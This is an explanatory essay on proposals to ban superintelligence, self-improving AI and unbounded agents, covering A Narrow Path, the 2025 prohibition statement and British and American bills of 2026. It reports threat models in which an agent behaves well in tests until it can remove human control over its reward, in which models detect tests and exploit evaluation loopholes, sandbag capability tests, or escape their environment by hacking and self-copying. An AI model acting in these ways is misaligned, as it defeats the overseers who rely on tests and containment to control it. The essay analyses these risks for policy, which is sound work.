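# Banning whole directions of AI research: superintelligence, self-improving systems and unbounded agents

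## What does it mean to ban a direction of AI research, and why would anyone want to?

A ban on a direction of AI research is a law or treaty that forbids a whole kind of work, whatever safeguards a developer offers. Its advocates have three main targets: superintelligence, AI that improves AI without people, and agents whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. The campaign group ControlAI published a plan for such bans, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* drew tens of thousands of signatures in 2025, and British and American legislators had bills by September 2026. Most advocates would keep today's systems in use and forbid only certain kinds of further development. Whether a ban can do that without restricting other AI work depends a good deal on how developers build the systems.

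### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers build it by deep learning, starting with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network makes a guess about an example, such as the hidden next word in a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess more accurate. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and ways of solving problems that no engineer wrote down. A further round of training, called post-training, shapes it into a usable product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

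This method matters to the argument over bans mainly because nobody can work out a large model's abilities or aims by inspecting its weights, which number in the hundreds of billions or more. Engineers find out what a model can do mostly by building and testing it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, estimates that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A top gaming graphics card would need about a thousand years to do half of that. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, favours regulating compute because inspectors can count it, the necessary chips are scarce, and more compute has so far meant more capable models. The last reason now holds less well. According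 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A count of training operations does not include the computation a model does when answering.

### What the advocates want to forbid

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) uses "agent" to mean an AI system that actively pursues goals. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is barely an agent. The same model becomes one when a developer gives it a goal, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a loop in which it acts, checks the result and acts again.

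An *unbounded* agent is one whose abilities or range of action nobody can reliably limit or predict in advance. A chess program is bounded because it can only move pieces on a board, even though it chooses its own moves. Nobody can list everything that a general model with internet access could do.

Superintelligence usually means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Aguirre sometimes sets a higher bar, requiring systems to outperform whole institutions, such as the entire community of theoretical physicists. There is no agreed definition, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper on moratoria, notes in a footnote.

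Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with little or no human work. Parts of this loop have existed for years. In 2024, Aguirre cited AI that wrote code, laid out chips and found faster algorithms, though he judged that people still mostly directed the process. He worried about a system that could make very large gains without human involvement, or in ways its designers had not anticipated.

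### Four kinds of rule

People often mistake an argument for one sort of restriction for an argument for another, so it helps to hold four of them apart.

A rule on uses forbids people from doing certain things with AI but doesn't restrict building it. Aguirre's example is a law against AI systems that impersonate humans.

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's approval before building or releasing a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty with a licensing regime. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

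A pause stops all frontier work for a time, whatever its aim. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known call for one, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

An outright ban prohibits one direction of research while other frontier work continues. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, proposed that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", even if the agents could pass a safety test. A ban that would be lifted once certain conditions were met, such as the two in the 2025 statement, is a moratorium.

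Real proposals mix these approaches. Scher and colleagues would license mid-sized training runs and prohibit any above 10²⁴ FLOP. Several models already on the market were trained with more compute than that.

### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates have put the case in many ways, but the core of it comes down to four premises:

1. The harm could be irreversible.
2. It could arrive before any test reveals it.
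3. A rule triggered by measured danger fails when the measurement misses.
4. A ban on the activity does not wait for a reading.

Scher and colleagues distinguish between reversible and irreversible AI risks. They think economic upheaval, cyberattacks and mass surveillance could be catastrophic, but that humanity would probably survive them and could respond. If AI permanently disempowered people, nobody would be in a position to correct the mistake. Researchers outside MIRI share this concern. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also named an irreversible loss of human control among the risks.

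People disagree about how likely such an outcome is, though hardly anyone denies that it would be permanent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents did not put the chance that high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, concludes that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

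Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement, one route to the harm, is less likely than people generally assume. He argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own self-improvement would produce, for the same familiar reasons that humans should hesitate to build smarter machines. He concludes that regulators should redouble their attention to other risks. The argument seems strongest for an AI that decides for itself whether to start improving itself. It is less reassuring about a company that deliberately runs the process with systems too compliant or too limited to object.

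The premise about tests has the most developed explanation, which comes from Cohen and colleagues. Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximise a reward, a numerical signal that people control. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it can work out that people may one day withhold the reward, and that the surest way to keep receiving it is to remove their control over it if an opportunity arises. Until then, the agent does best by behaving well. A test will therefore tend to find nothing wrong exactly when the agent is capable enough to be dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to uncover the tendency.

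The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models distinguish test settings from real deployment, and find loopholes in evaluations, more often than they did a year earlier. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs, or what risk it poses, afterwards. These findings make it hard to treat a passed test as proof of safety, though they do not establish that a catastrophic system would pass its tests.

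Some scientists worried about loss of control still think measurement is useful. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, called for better testing methods and for developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the red lines. Yoshua Bengio signed the statement in March 2024 and co-authored the Cohen article in April.

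The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, and the reason reveals a weakness in the third premise. If a regulator must find danger before it can act, and its tests catch 95% of dangerous models, the chance that it misses at least one of twenty dangerous models is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (This assumes the misses are independent. If the models share whatever trait defeats the tests, the misses will cluster.) But a licensing law can put the burden on the developer, as the Beijing signatories wanted, so that no licence is granted without a convincing demonstration of safety. The premise applies to such a law only if the demonstration can be wrong. The signatories would have accepted empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A sound proof would answer the objection, but evaluations would have the same problem as the regulator's tests, and Aguirre,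 who would like to see proofs, describes the techniques for producing them as currently absent.

The remaining claim is that a ban does not wait for a measurement of danger. Under Article I of the full draft of the MIRI agreement (2025), the parties would give up both superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Scher and colleagues say they set their limit so low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

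Enforcing a ban still requires deciding which research it covers. An inspector can enforce a compute limit by counting operations, which is much easier than measuring danger, though the count is only a proxy for it. There is no such number for a ban on research "toward" superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a law paper, argues that law cannot easily define in computational terms when a machine has become too much like a human mind, and that prohibition alone seldom halts a technology, which may simply move underground or offshore. The policy writer Dean Ball made a related complaint about the 2025 statement, saying it lacked any detail on how to implement a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. States may also have an incentive to cheat, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

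Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish that a ban is justified, because they leave out its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They say theirs would sacrifice beneficial capabilities, the American lead in AI, some protection for sensitive information, and money for industry and investors, and that it would open some paths to authoritarian abuse. The case for a ban therefore also depends on the claim that waiting would do less harm than being wrong, a claim with its own history.

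### From Good to Aguirre

The idea of runaway machine intelligence first appeared in the literature as a reason to build such machines soon. The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He mentioned that condition only in passing, but the case for a ban rests largely on doubt that it would hold.

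Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many have since questioned this, as Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good's argument shows that a machine could use each improvement to find more, but not how many more. Suppose each unit of improvement lets the machine find *r* further units, so the total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the total approaches 2 as the gains shrink toward zero. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something else stops it.

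In March 2023, the pause letter turned the concern into a demand for a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on all key actors. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The signatories said they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general, and they cited human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for restraint. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter contained nothing on how the pause would be verified.

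A year later, a smaller dialogue in Beijing produced a more specific statement. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that 24 experts signed it on 10 and 11 March 2024, including three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. They set five red lines. The first ruled out AI that can copy or improve itself without a human's explicit approval and help, and it also counted creating new systems of similar or greater ability as copying. The others concerned power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. The rule on self-improvement is not an outright ban, since it allows the work if a human approves and helps, but Chinese and Western scientists did agree in writing that AI should not do this work on its own.

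Aguirre went further that September. He wanted an indefinite hard limit that would keep AI short of what he called superhuman general-purpose AI, and his worked example capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP and running speed at 10¹⁶ operations per second. He argued that most of what people want from AI is possible under such a cap. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. For benefits that only superhuman systems could bring, he argued that almost everyone will still enjoy them if humanity waits until it can build the systems safely, while rushing could end in disaster for all. But people who die during the wait would miss those benefits, and the possible gains Aguirre lists include cures for disease and the reversal of ageing. He grants that for these technologies the question is whether having them sooner is worth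 the risk.

He also acknowledges that a cap might not last. In image recognition, he notes, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models followed that curve, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in five years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Compute might become largely irrelevant. In that case, Aguirre writes, closing the gate would require a regime based on risk or capability, and regulators would again depend on the kind of measurement that is a concern in the third premise.

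## What do A Narrow Path and the 2025 statement ask governments to forbid?

A compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations, so a ban meant to last for decades also needs other rules. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published on 7 October 2024, is an early attempt to write a full set of rules. Its lead author, Andrea Miotti, is ControlAI's founder and director. He and his co-authors assume that AI could cause human extinction, and ask how to prevent that for at least 20 years without one country imposing its will on the others.

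A fixed limit on computation may not stay effective for 20 years, because achieving the same result could take less computation each year. Aguirre cites a yearly 2.5-fold saving from image recognition, which would compound over 20 years to a factor of roughly 90 million. A training run at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need only about 10¹⁸, which one of today's top gaming cards could do in about an hour. General-purpose models may not follow this curve, and few trends last two decades, but even ten years of it would cut the requirement by a factor of nearly 10,000.

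Miotti makes the same point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He calls compute an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, though the best one regulators have. His examples include the Chinchilla scaling laws, which brought large gains from the same amount of compute by dividing it better between a model's size and its training data, and OpenAI's o1, a model that computes for longer before it answers. He therefore wants "defense in depth", meaning several different safeguards, so that a project that gets past one still faces the others.

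### Three phases and twenty years

*A Narrow Path* proposes a plan with three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries should immediately set up laws and institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions, because national bans could collapse if rival states or rogue groups kept developing it. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would develop a theory of intelligence and ways to measure it, and engineers would use them to build what the plan calls transformative AI under human control.

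Miotti uses "transformative AI" to mean tools that bring economic growth and scientific progress, as distinct from superintelligence. He does not present superintelligence as something to build after a waiting period. A Narrow Path is therefore more restrictive in its aims than the 2025 statement, which sets conditions for lifting its prohibition.

The figure of 20 years is partly a drafting device. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti calls it a "forcing function". It made the authors ask whether the whole package would stop superintelligence for that long, rather than whether each measure would help a little. The number also reflects how slowly governments work. The authors thought superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years, with the upper figure allowing for a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs. Miotti says that people who know how long it takes to build institutions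 tend to find 20 years too short, if anything.

The comparison with a proof overstates how well this package can be checked. A mathematician can check each step of a proof, but checking the package requires forecasting algorithms, chips and politics two decades ahead.

### What Phase 0 prohibits

In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and his co-authors set four conditions for safety and propose policies to enforce them. David Wood, a futurist who chaired a webinar on the plan, lists the policies in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), on his blog dw2. The policies include two direct prohibitions, a requirement for safety justifications, and a licensing regime with limits on how generally intelligent a system may be.

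Superintelligence falls under the last of these conditions, which forbids any AI system able to reach a superhuman level at general tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess would be legal, because it is superhuman at only one thing. The condition is meant to block the most ordinary route to superintelligence, in which people keep building larger and better general models until one surpasses everybody.

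ControlAI's later campaign document, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, asks for a ban on the "deliberate development" of superintelligence. That wording would cover a company that announces superintelligence as its goal, but not one that reaches it while trying to build a better office assistant. Licensing covers the second company because a regulator can refuse a licence whatever the developer intends. Wood lists three licences: a training licence for making a model, a compute licence for the hardware, and an application licence for what people do with the model.

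The next prohibition is on AI playing a major role in research or development that makes AI systems better. The plan exempts trivial help, such as a coding assistant that corrects typing errors, but not a language model that trains itself by adjusting its own parameters. Wood's list includes the qualifier "at machine speed", and speed is the main concern here. Miotti and his co-authors want any loop in which AI improves AI to stay slow enough for people to supervise and understand. They also worry that someone could use self-improving AI to get around the other limits. If AI systems doing research raised the yearly gain in efficiency from 2.5-fold to tenfold, the computation needed for a given result would fall a hundredfold in two years instead of five. The ban therefore protects the compute limits as well as guarding against an intelligence explosion.

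A third rule forbids AI that can break out of its environment, meaning the computers, networks and permissions its developer has given it. Hacking is the obvious way to do this, and ControlAI names it as a precursor (an ability that falls short of superintelligence but could help produce it). Regulators can inspect a data centre or order a developer to switch a model off, but these powers do little if the model has copied itself elsewhere.

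An audience member at Wood's webinar asked whether dangerous experiments could go ahead in tightly secured facilities, as some biological research does. Wood replied that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that a powerful enough AI might find a physical or psychological way out of any confinement. He concluded that it would be better to forbid some experiments until it is clear they would be safe. The rule is stricter than a ban on escaping because it also covers a system that could break out but never tries to.

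The remaining condition is a ban on unbounded AI. The other rules name particular dangers, but a regulator cannot apply them to a model whose abilities nobody knows. This condition requires the developer to supply a valid safety justification. Wood's heading applies the requirement to deployment. ControlAI now asks companies to demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities "before they run it", which would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

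Miotti would not accept the usual training methods as a justification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce highly rated ones. He compares this to using candy and a stick to train an animal you don't understand. He argues that the method may produce good behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model represents what it has learned or what it will do in a new environment. It also doesn't stop a less careful competitor.

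Miotti says that ControlAI opposes only superintelligence, and that most labour could be automated without it, but the plan's condition on unbounded AI could forbid more than that. He also says on the podcast that developers cannot predict which abilities their models will have. Scaling laws relate compute to general performance, but they can't be used to predict when a model will start to code or persuade at a given human level. If nobody can bound a general-purpose model's abilities, a strict reading of the condition would forbid many models that are nowhere near superintelligent. A lenient reading would allow them, but on the kind of evidence that the plan treats as weak. How much AI development the plan would stop therefore depends on how the safety justification is worded.

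### Why several bans, and what could defeat them together

Suppose a company trains a modest model that satisfies the ceiling on general ability, then uses it to search for training methods that would produce a much stronger model on the same hardware. The ceiling would not stop this until the stronger model existed, but the ban on AI improving AI would apply from the start. If the company concealed the research, it would still need a safety justification to run the stronger model. If that justification was wrong, the rule against systems that can break out should at least have kept the model where its owners could turn it off.

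How much this overlap helps depends on whether the rules fail independently. Suppose each of the four rules catches 80% of the dangerous projects that reach it. If failures are independent, a project has a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴) of evading all four. But three of the rules (the ceiling, the rule on breaking out and the safety justification) depend largely on someone measuring what a model can do. A model could defeat all three at once by deliberately performing badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In the extreme case where those three always fail together, the chance of evading all four rises to 4% (0.2²), which is 25 times as high. The ban on AI improving AI is less vulnerable to sandbagging, because an inspector can in principle enforce it by looking at how a company does its research.

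Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a policy sprint with ControlAI on 13 June 2025, in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. In one entry, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined six of the plan's policies. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, an inequitable licensing framework, no planning for rare and extreme events, and too little incentive for states to sign the treaty. A reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted sandbagging and the weak incentives. A single competition entry carries less weight than a long study would, but both problems the reviewer highlighted are serious.

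Miotti argues that countries should cooperate because none of them can win the race. If anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, he says, humanity loses and "the only winner is super intelligence". A government that believes this has a reason to cooperate without being offered anything in return, but one that thinks the risk is small, or that its own engineers can manage it, sees mainly what it would give up. To persuade governments of the second kind, Wood suggests guaranteeing countries that give up some of their AI ambitions a share of the benefits from safer, "passive" AI. For a country that leads in AI, though, that share would have to match what it expects to gain by going ahead alone.

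Giftson wanted to add oversight starting with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. The moratorium would deal with sandbagging more reliably than better tests would, because it would not depend on test results. It would also stop much of the development that ControlAI says it wants to leave alone. Giftson wrote that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

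Readers raised other objections when Miotti and his co-authors announced the plan online. One saw its main weakness in the fact that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block better algorithms. Another checked the sources behind the introduction and judged only about half of its factual claims to be well supported. For the claim that people can create AI to rival humanity, for example, the authors cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. (The critic thought the claim itself was probably true.)

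The longest exchange concerned the ban on AI improving AI. A reader argued that the ban would be too unpopular to pass or, if legislators weakened it, too weak to be useful, and that the other three conditions already covered most of the danger. ControlAI replied that the ban would leave most harmless software untouched because it applied only to "found systems", meaning systems that come out of mathematical optimisation instead of being written by a programmer. The reader asked whether that definition also covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since optimisation finds their weights. It does, as ControlAI worded it. The definition protects ordinary software, which was never the reader's concern, but not a programmer who uses a language model to work on AI. That programmer would have to rely on the plan's exception for trivial help, which is hard to distinguish from a major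 role.

### The 2025 statement

The statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, a year after the plan, is only one sentence long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after two conditions are met. Scientists must reach a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The threshold for superintelligence is "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the context paragraph above the statement, but "most cognitive tasks" in the launch press release. The second threshold is lower, and the difference would matter a good deal in a law.

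The release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names signatories who rarely sign the same thing. The institute's website now dates it to March 2026. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others are Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

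The newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. By 26 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as signed the 2023 pause letter. The total doesn't measure public opinion, since people who disagree have nothing to sign. The range of signatories is better evidence, though it shows the demand's political reach more than its technical merit. Bannon and Rice have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligence, but their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the demand as one party's project.

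The institute commissioned a national poll in the United States. Hardin reports that 64% wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. His release does not give the sample size or the wording of the questions. Both matter, but the wording probably matters more, because few respondents will have had a settled view of superintelligence before an interviewer described it to them. In the institute's own summary, which a reader quoted online the day after the launch, people object to "superhuman AI" until it is "proven" to meet the standard. This is not quite the same as waiting for scientists to agree about superintelligence.

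Supporters have also overstated the results. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who support the status quo from 100, but the remainder would include people who had no opinion or who wanted superintelligence built quickly under some regulation. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says the poll found 64% agreement with the statement. But as Hardin describes the question, those respondents agreed with something close to the first condition, and the figure doesn't measure support for the second.

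### Who decides when the conditions hold?

The statement does not say who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, or how large a majority counts as broad. The choice of judge could decide the outcome. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, which a company could present as a consensus on safety. A campaigner could answer that no other industry would claim such a consensus when more than a third of its experts saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The campaigner has the stronger argument, but a court would need a number or a named body to settle the question.

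Choosing the experts would be difficult too. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that would profit if governments lifted the ban. Governments would lose their knowledge by excluding them, but would otherwise give an interested party a say in whether to lift the ban. A government could appoint an independent panel, but people would then fight over whom to appoint.

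Any consensus about a system that nobody may build would have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* is a programme for producing this kind of evidence. Miotti compares the field today with the time before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but had no scale. He thinks a science of intelligence would let engineers predict what a system will be able to do before they build it.

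People who developed temperature scales could check them against hot and cold objects. Under a ban, researchers could calibrate a scale of intelligence only on systems below the forbidden level, and would have to trust it above that level. They could reject a theory that failed on weaker systems, but if it passed, they would still have to judge whether superintelligence behaves differently in some way that matters. Cohen and colleagues' argument about agents that behave well until they can take control is a reason to expect that it might. So consensus is possible, but it would have to rest on an unusually well-understood theory rather than a record of good behaviour. The ban on AI improving AI might slow the search for that theory, since it could prevent AI from playing a major role in some of the research.

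The signatories don't seem to agree on whether the condition can ever be met. In Hardin's release, Bengio says that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must learn to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, no honest consensus on controllability can form, and the moratorium he signed is a permanent ban. Both men could sign the statement as worded, which helps to explain the breadth of the coalition, but they would probably disagree once somebody claimed that the first condition had been met.

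"Strong public buy-in" is vaguer still. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the signatories don't say which country's public they mean, although a superintelligence would affect everyone. Poll respondents who object only until scientists agree would drop their objection at that point, so public approval could follow scientific consensus without much separate debate. Some signatories also worry about lost jobs, lost liberties and human dignity. A finding that the system is controllable would not resolve those worries, but the public could still withhold its approval because of them.

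The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions a minimum, so a legislature could keep the ban for other reasons even after both are met.

### From a sentence to a law

Dean Ball is right that the statement gives no detail on how to implement a moratorium. How much that matters depends on the statement's purpose, which the Future of Life Institute describes as creating "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge is something everybody knows and knows that others know, so a politician who shares the worry can say so without expecting to be alone. A short sentence serves that purpose better than a draft statute would. But because the statement leaves out the details, nobody can cite its 71,390 signatures as support for a particular definition, penalty or enforcement agency.

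Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who signed the statement, said at its launch that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The proposal only partly resembles licensing, which would let a company go ahead once it proved its own system safe. Under the statement, that company would still have to wait until scientists broadly agreed and the public approved, which makes the proposal a moratorium, though it may be a justified one. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence and security think-tank, drops Russell's qualification and argues that the common-sense response to an extinction risk is to prevent superintelligence "outright" instead of expecting the industry to stop gambling.

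ControlAI responds to the missing detail by taking draft laws to legislators. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and its precursors. They then brief everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask them to take a public position. Countries would pass domestic laws first and build pressure for a treaty as they did so. Early movers would still face the incentive problem from the red-teaming sprint, because they would limit their own companies before they had any assurance that rivals would do the same. A country with no frontier developers could easily accept such limits, but its ban would prevent little unless other countries followed its example.

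ControlAI first tried the method on British parliamentarians. In less than three months, more than 20 of them, from several parties, publicly supported the campaign. ControlAI says that is over a third of those it had briefed. This is a high success rate for a small organisation, though parliamentarians who agree to such a briefing are probably more sympathetic than average. ControlAI describes the supporters as recognising the risk of extinction and supporting binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A supporter of licensing could agree to both, so the figure doesn't show how many of them would vote for a prohibition.

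## How do the British and American bills of 2026 turn the idea into law?

The ban on "deliberate development" in *The Direct Institutional Plan* would not have covered a company that reached superintelligence while trying to build something else. When ControlAI turned its demand into a bill for the British Parliament, it covered such cases by making it a crime to develop superintelligence recklessly as well as intentionally. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

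In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The American bill adds a pause and licensing to the ban. The British bill has no licences and relies mainly on criminal law, although ControlAI's own 2024 plan included three kinds of licence.

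### What would become a crime in Britain

The definition of superintelligence in Sobel's bill, which Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes, differs by one word from the one in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft that ControlAI published beforehand. Other clauses may have changed too, but the draft is probably a close guide to what Sobel introduced. It covers AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. These are its main offences:

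| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention or reckless disregard | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | The same |
| Automating AI research | Intention | The same |
| Ignoring the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine, at a level the Home Secretary sets |
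| Falsifying, destroying or hiding required information | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Obstructing an inspector or disobeying an official order | Intention to obstruct; for disobedience, no reasonable excuse | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

A person commits the first offence by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, whether or not they succeed. On a literal reading, a student who sincerely tried to build one on a laptop would be guilty, however hopeless the project, though a judge could consider the circumstances in sentencing.

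The word "facilitating" widens the offence considerably. Under ControlAI's draft, it includes any activity designed to make an AI materially better at one of four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The AI must be able to do these things with little meaningful human direction, but the list still covers some fairly ordinary commercial aims. An automated trader that earned enough to rent its own servers would have the financial skill. The dangerous technologies include autonomous vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so an AI that could design a self-driving car mostly by itself might also qualify.

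It is no defence to the intentional offence that the developer meant well, was doing research for another purpose, or followed a voluntary safety code. For example, a security company might train an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, so that they can fix the weaknesses. Because the AI could use the same ability against anyone else, the company's engineers could face life imprisonment for work that has nothing to do with superintelligence. So could safety testers who train a model on hacking tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. Exempting authorised security work and testing would solve this problem, but the draft does not do so.

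Suppose a company trains a better office assistant, and the assistant also becomes much better at breaking into networks. Under the recklessness offence, a court would presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development, because the training improved a precursor skill. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

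Ignoring the Home Secretary's precautions would normally be enough to prove the company reckless, if the breach was connected with the risk. The court would also have to consider any extra precautions the company had taken to stop a superintelligence from arising, but not its plans for containing one afterwards. In this way the draft puts into practice the idea of a ban that applies whatever safeguards a developer offers.

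The test is also stricter than the one English courts generally use. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, defendants have usually had to be aware of a risk to be found reckless. Under the draft, failing to give the risk due consideration could be enough. That makes some sense for an industry whose members might otherwise benefit from not asking what their models can do, but it is a low threshold for an offence that carries a life sentence.

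### Powers over chips, skills and research

Criminal penalties come too late if someone has already built a banned system, so Part 3 of ControlAI's draft gives the Home Secretary powers over precursors, starting with compute. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers of AI chips and computing services, giving priority to the largest. Each designated supplier would have to record who its customers are, how much compute they get and, as far as it knows, what they want it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its compute to break the law.

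The draft does not cap compute, however, even though the director of the group behind it called compute the best stand-in for intelligence that regulators have. A British developer could train a model of any size. The main restrictions apply to skills instead. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against improving them, including filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the forbidden behaviour. Developers would also have to watch for harmless abilities that carry over to restricted ones, as programming might to hacking. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that they were adequate and no broader than necessary, and then review that assessment at least every six months.

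The hardest part would be deciding how much improvement is acceptable. The draft calls an improvement "material" if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the AI's capacity. The Home Secretary could set numerical thresholds, but a court could treat them only as evidence, so a company that stayed below a threshold might still be prosecuted. Part 3 ends with a flat ban on automated AI research.

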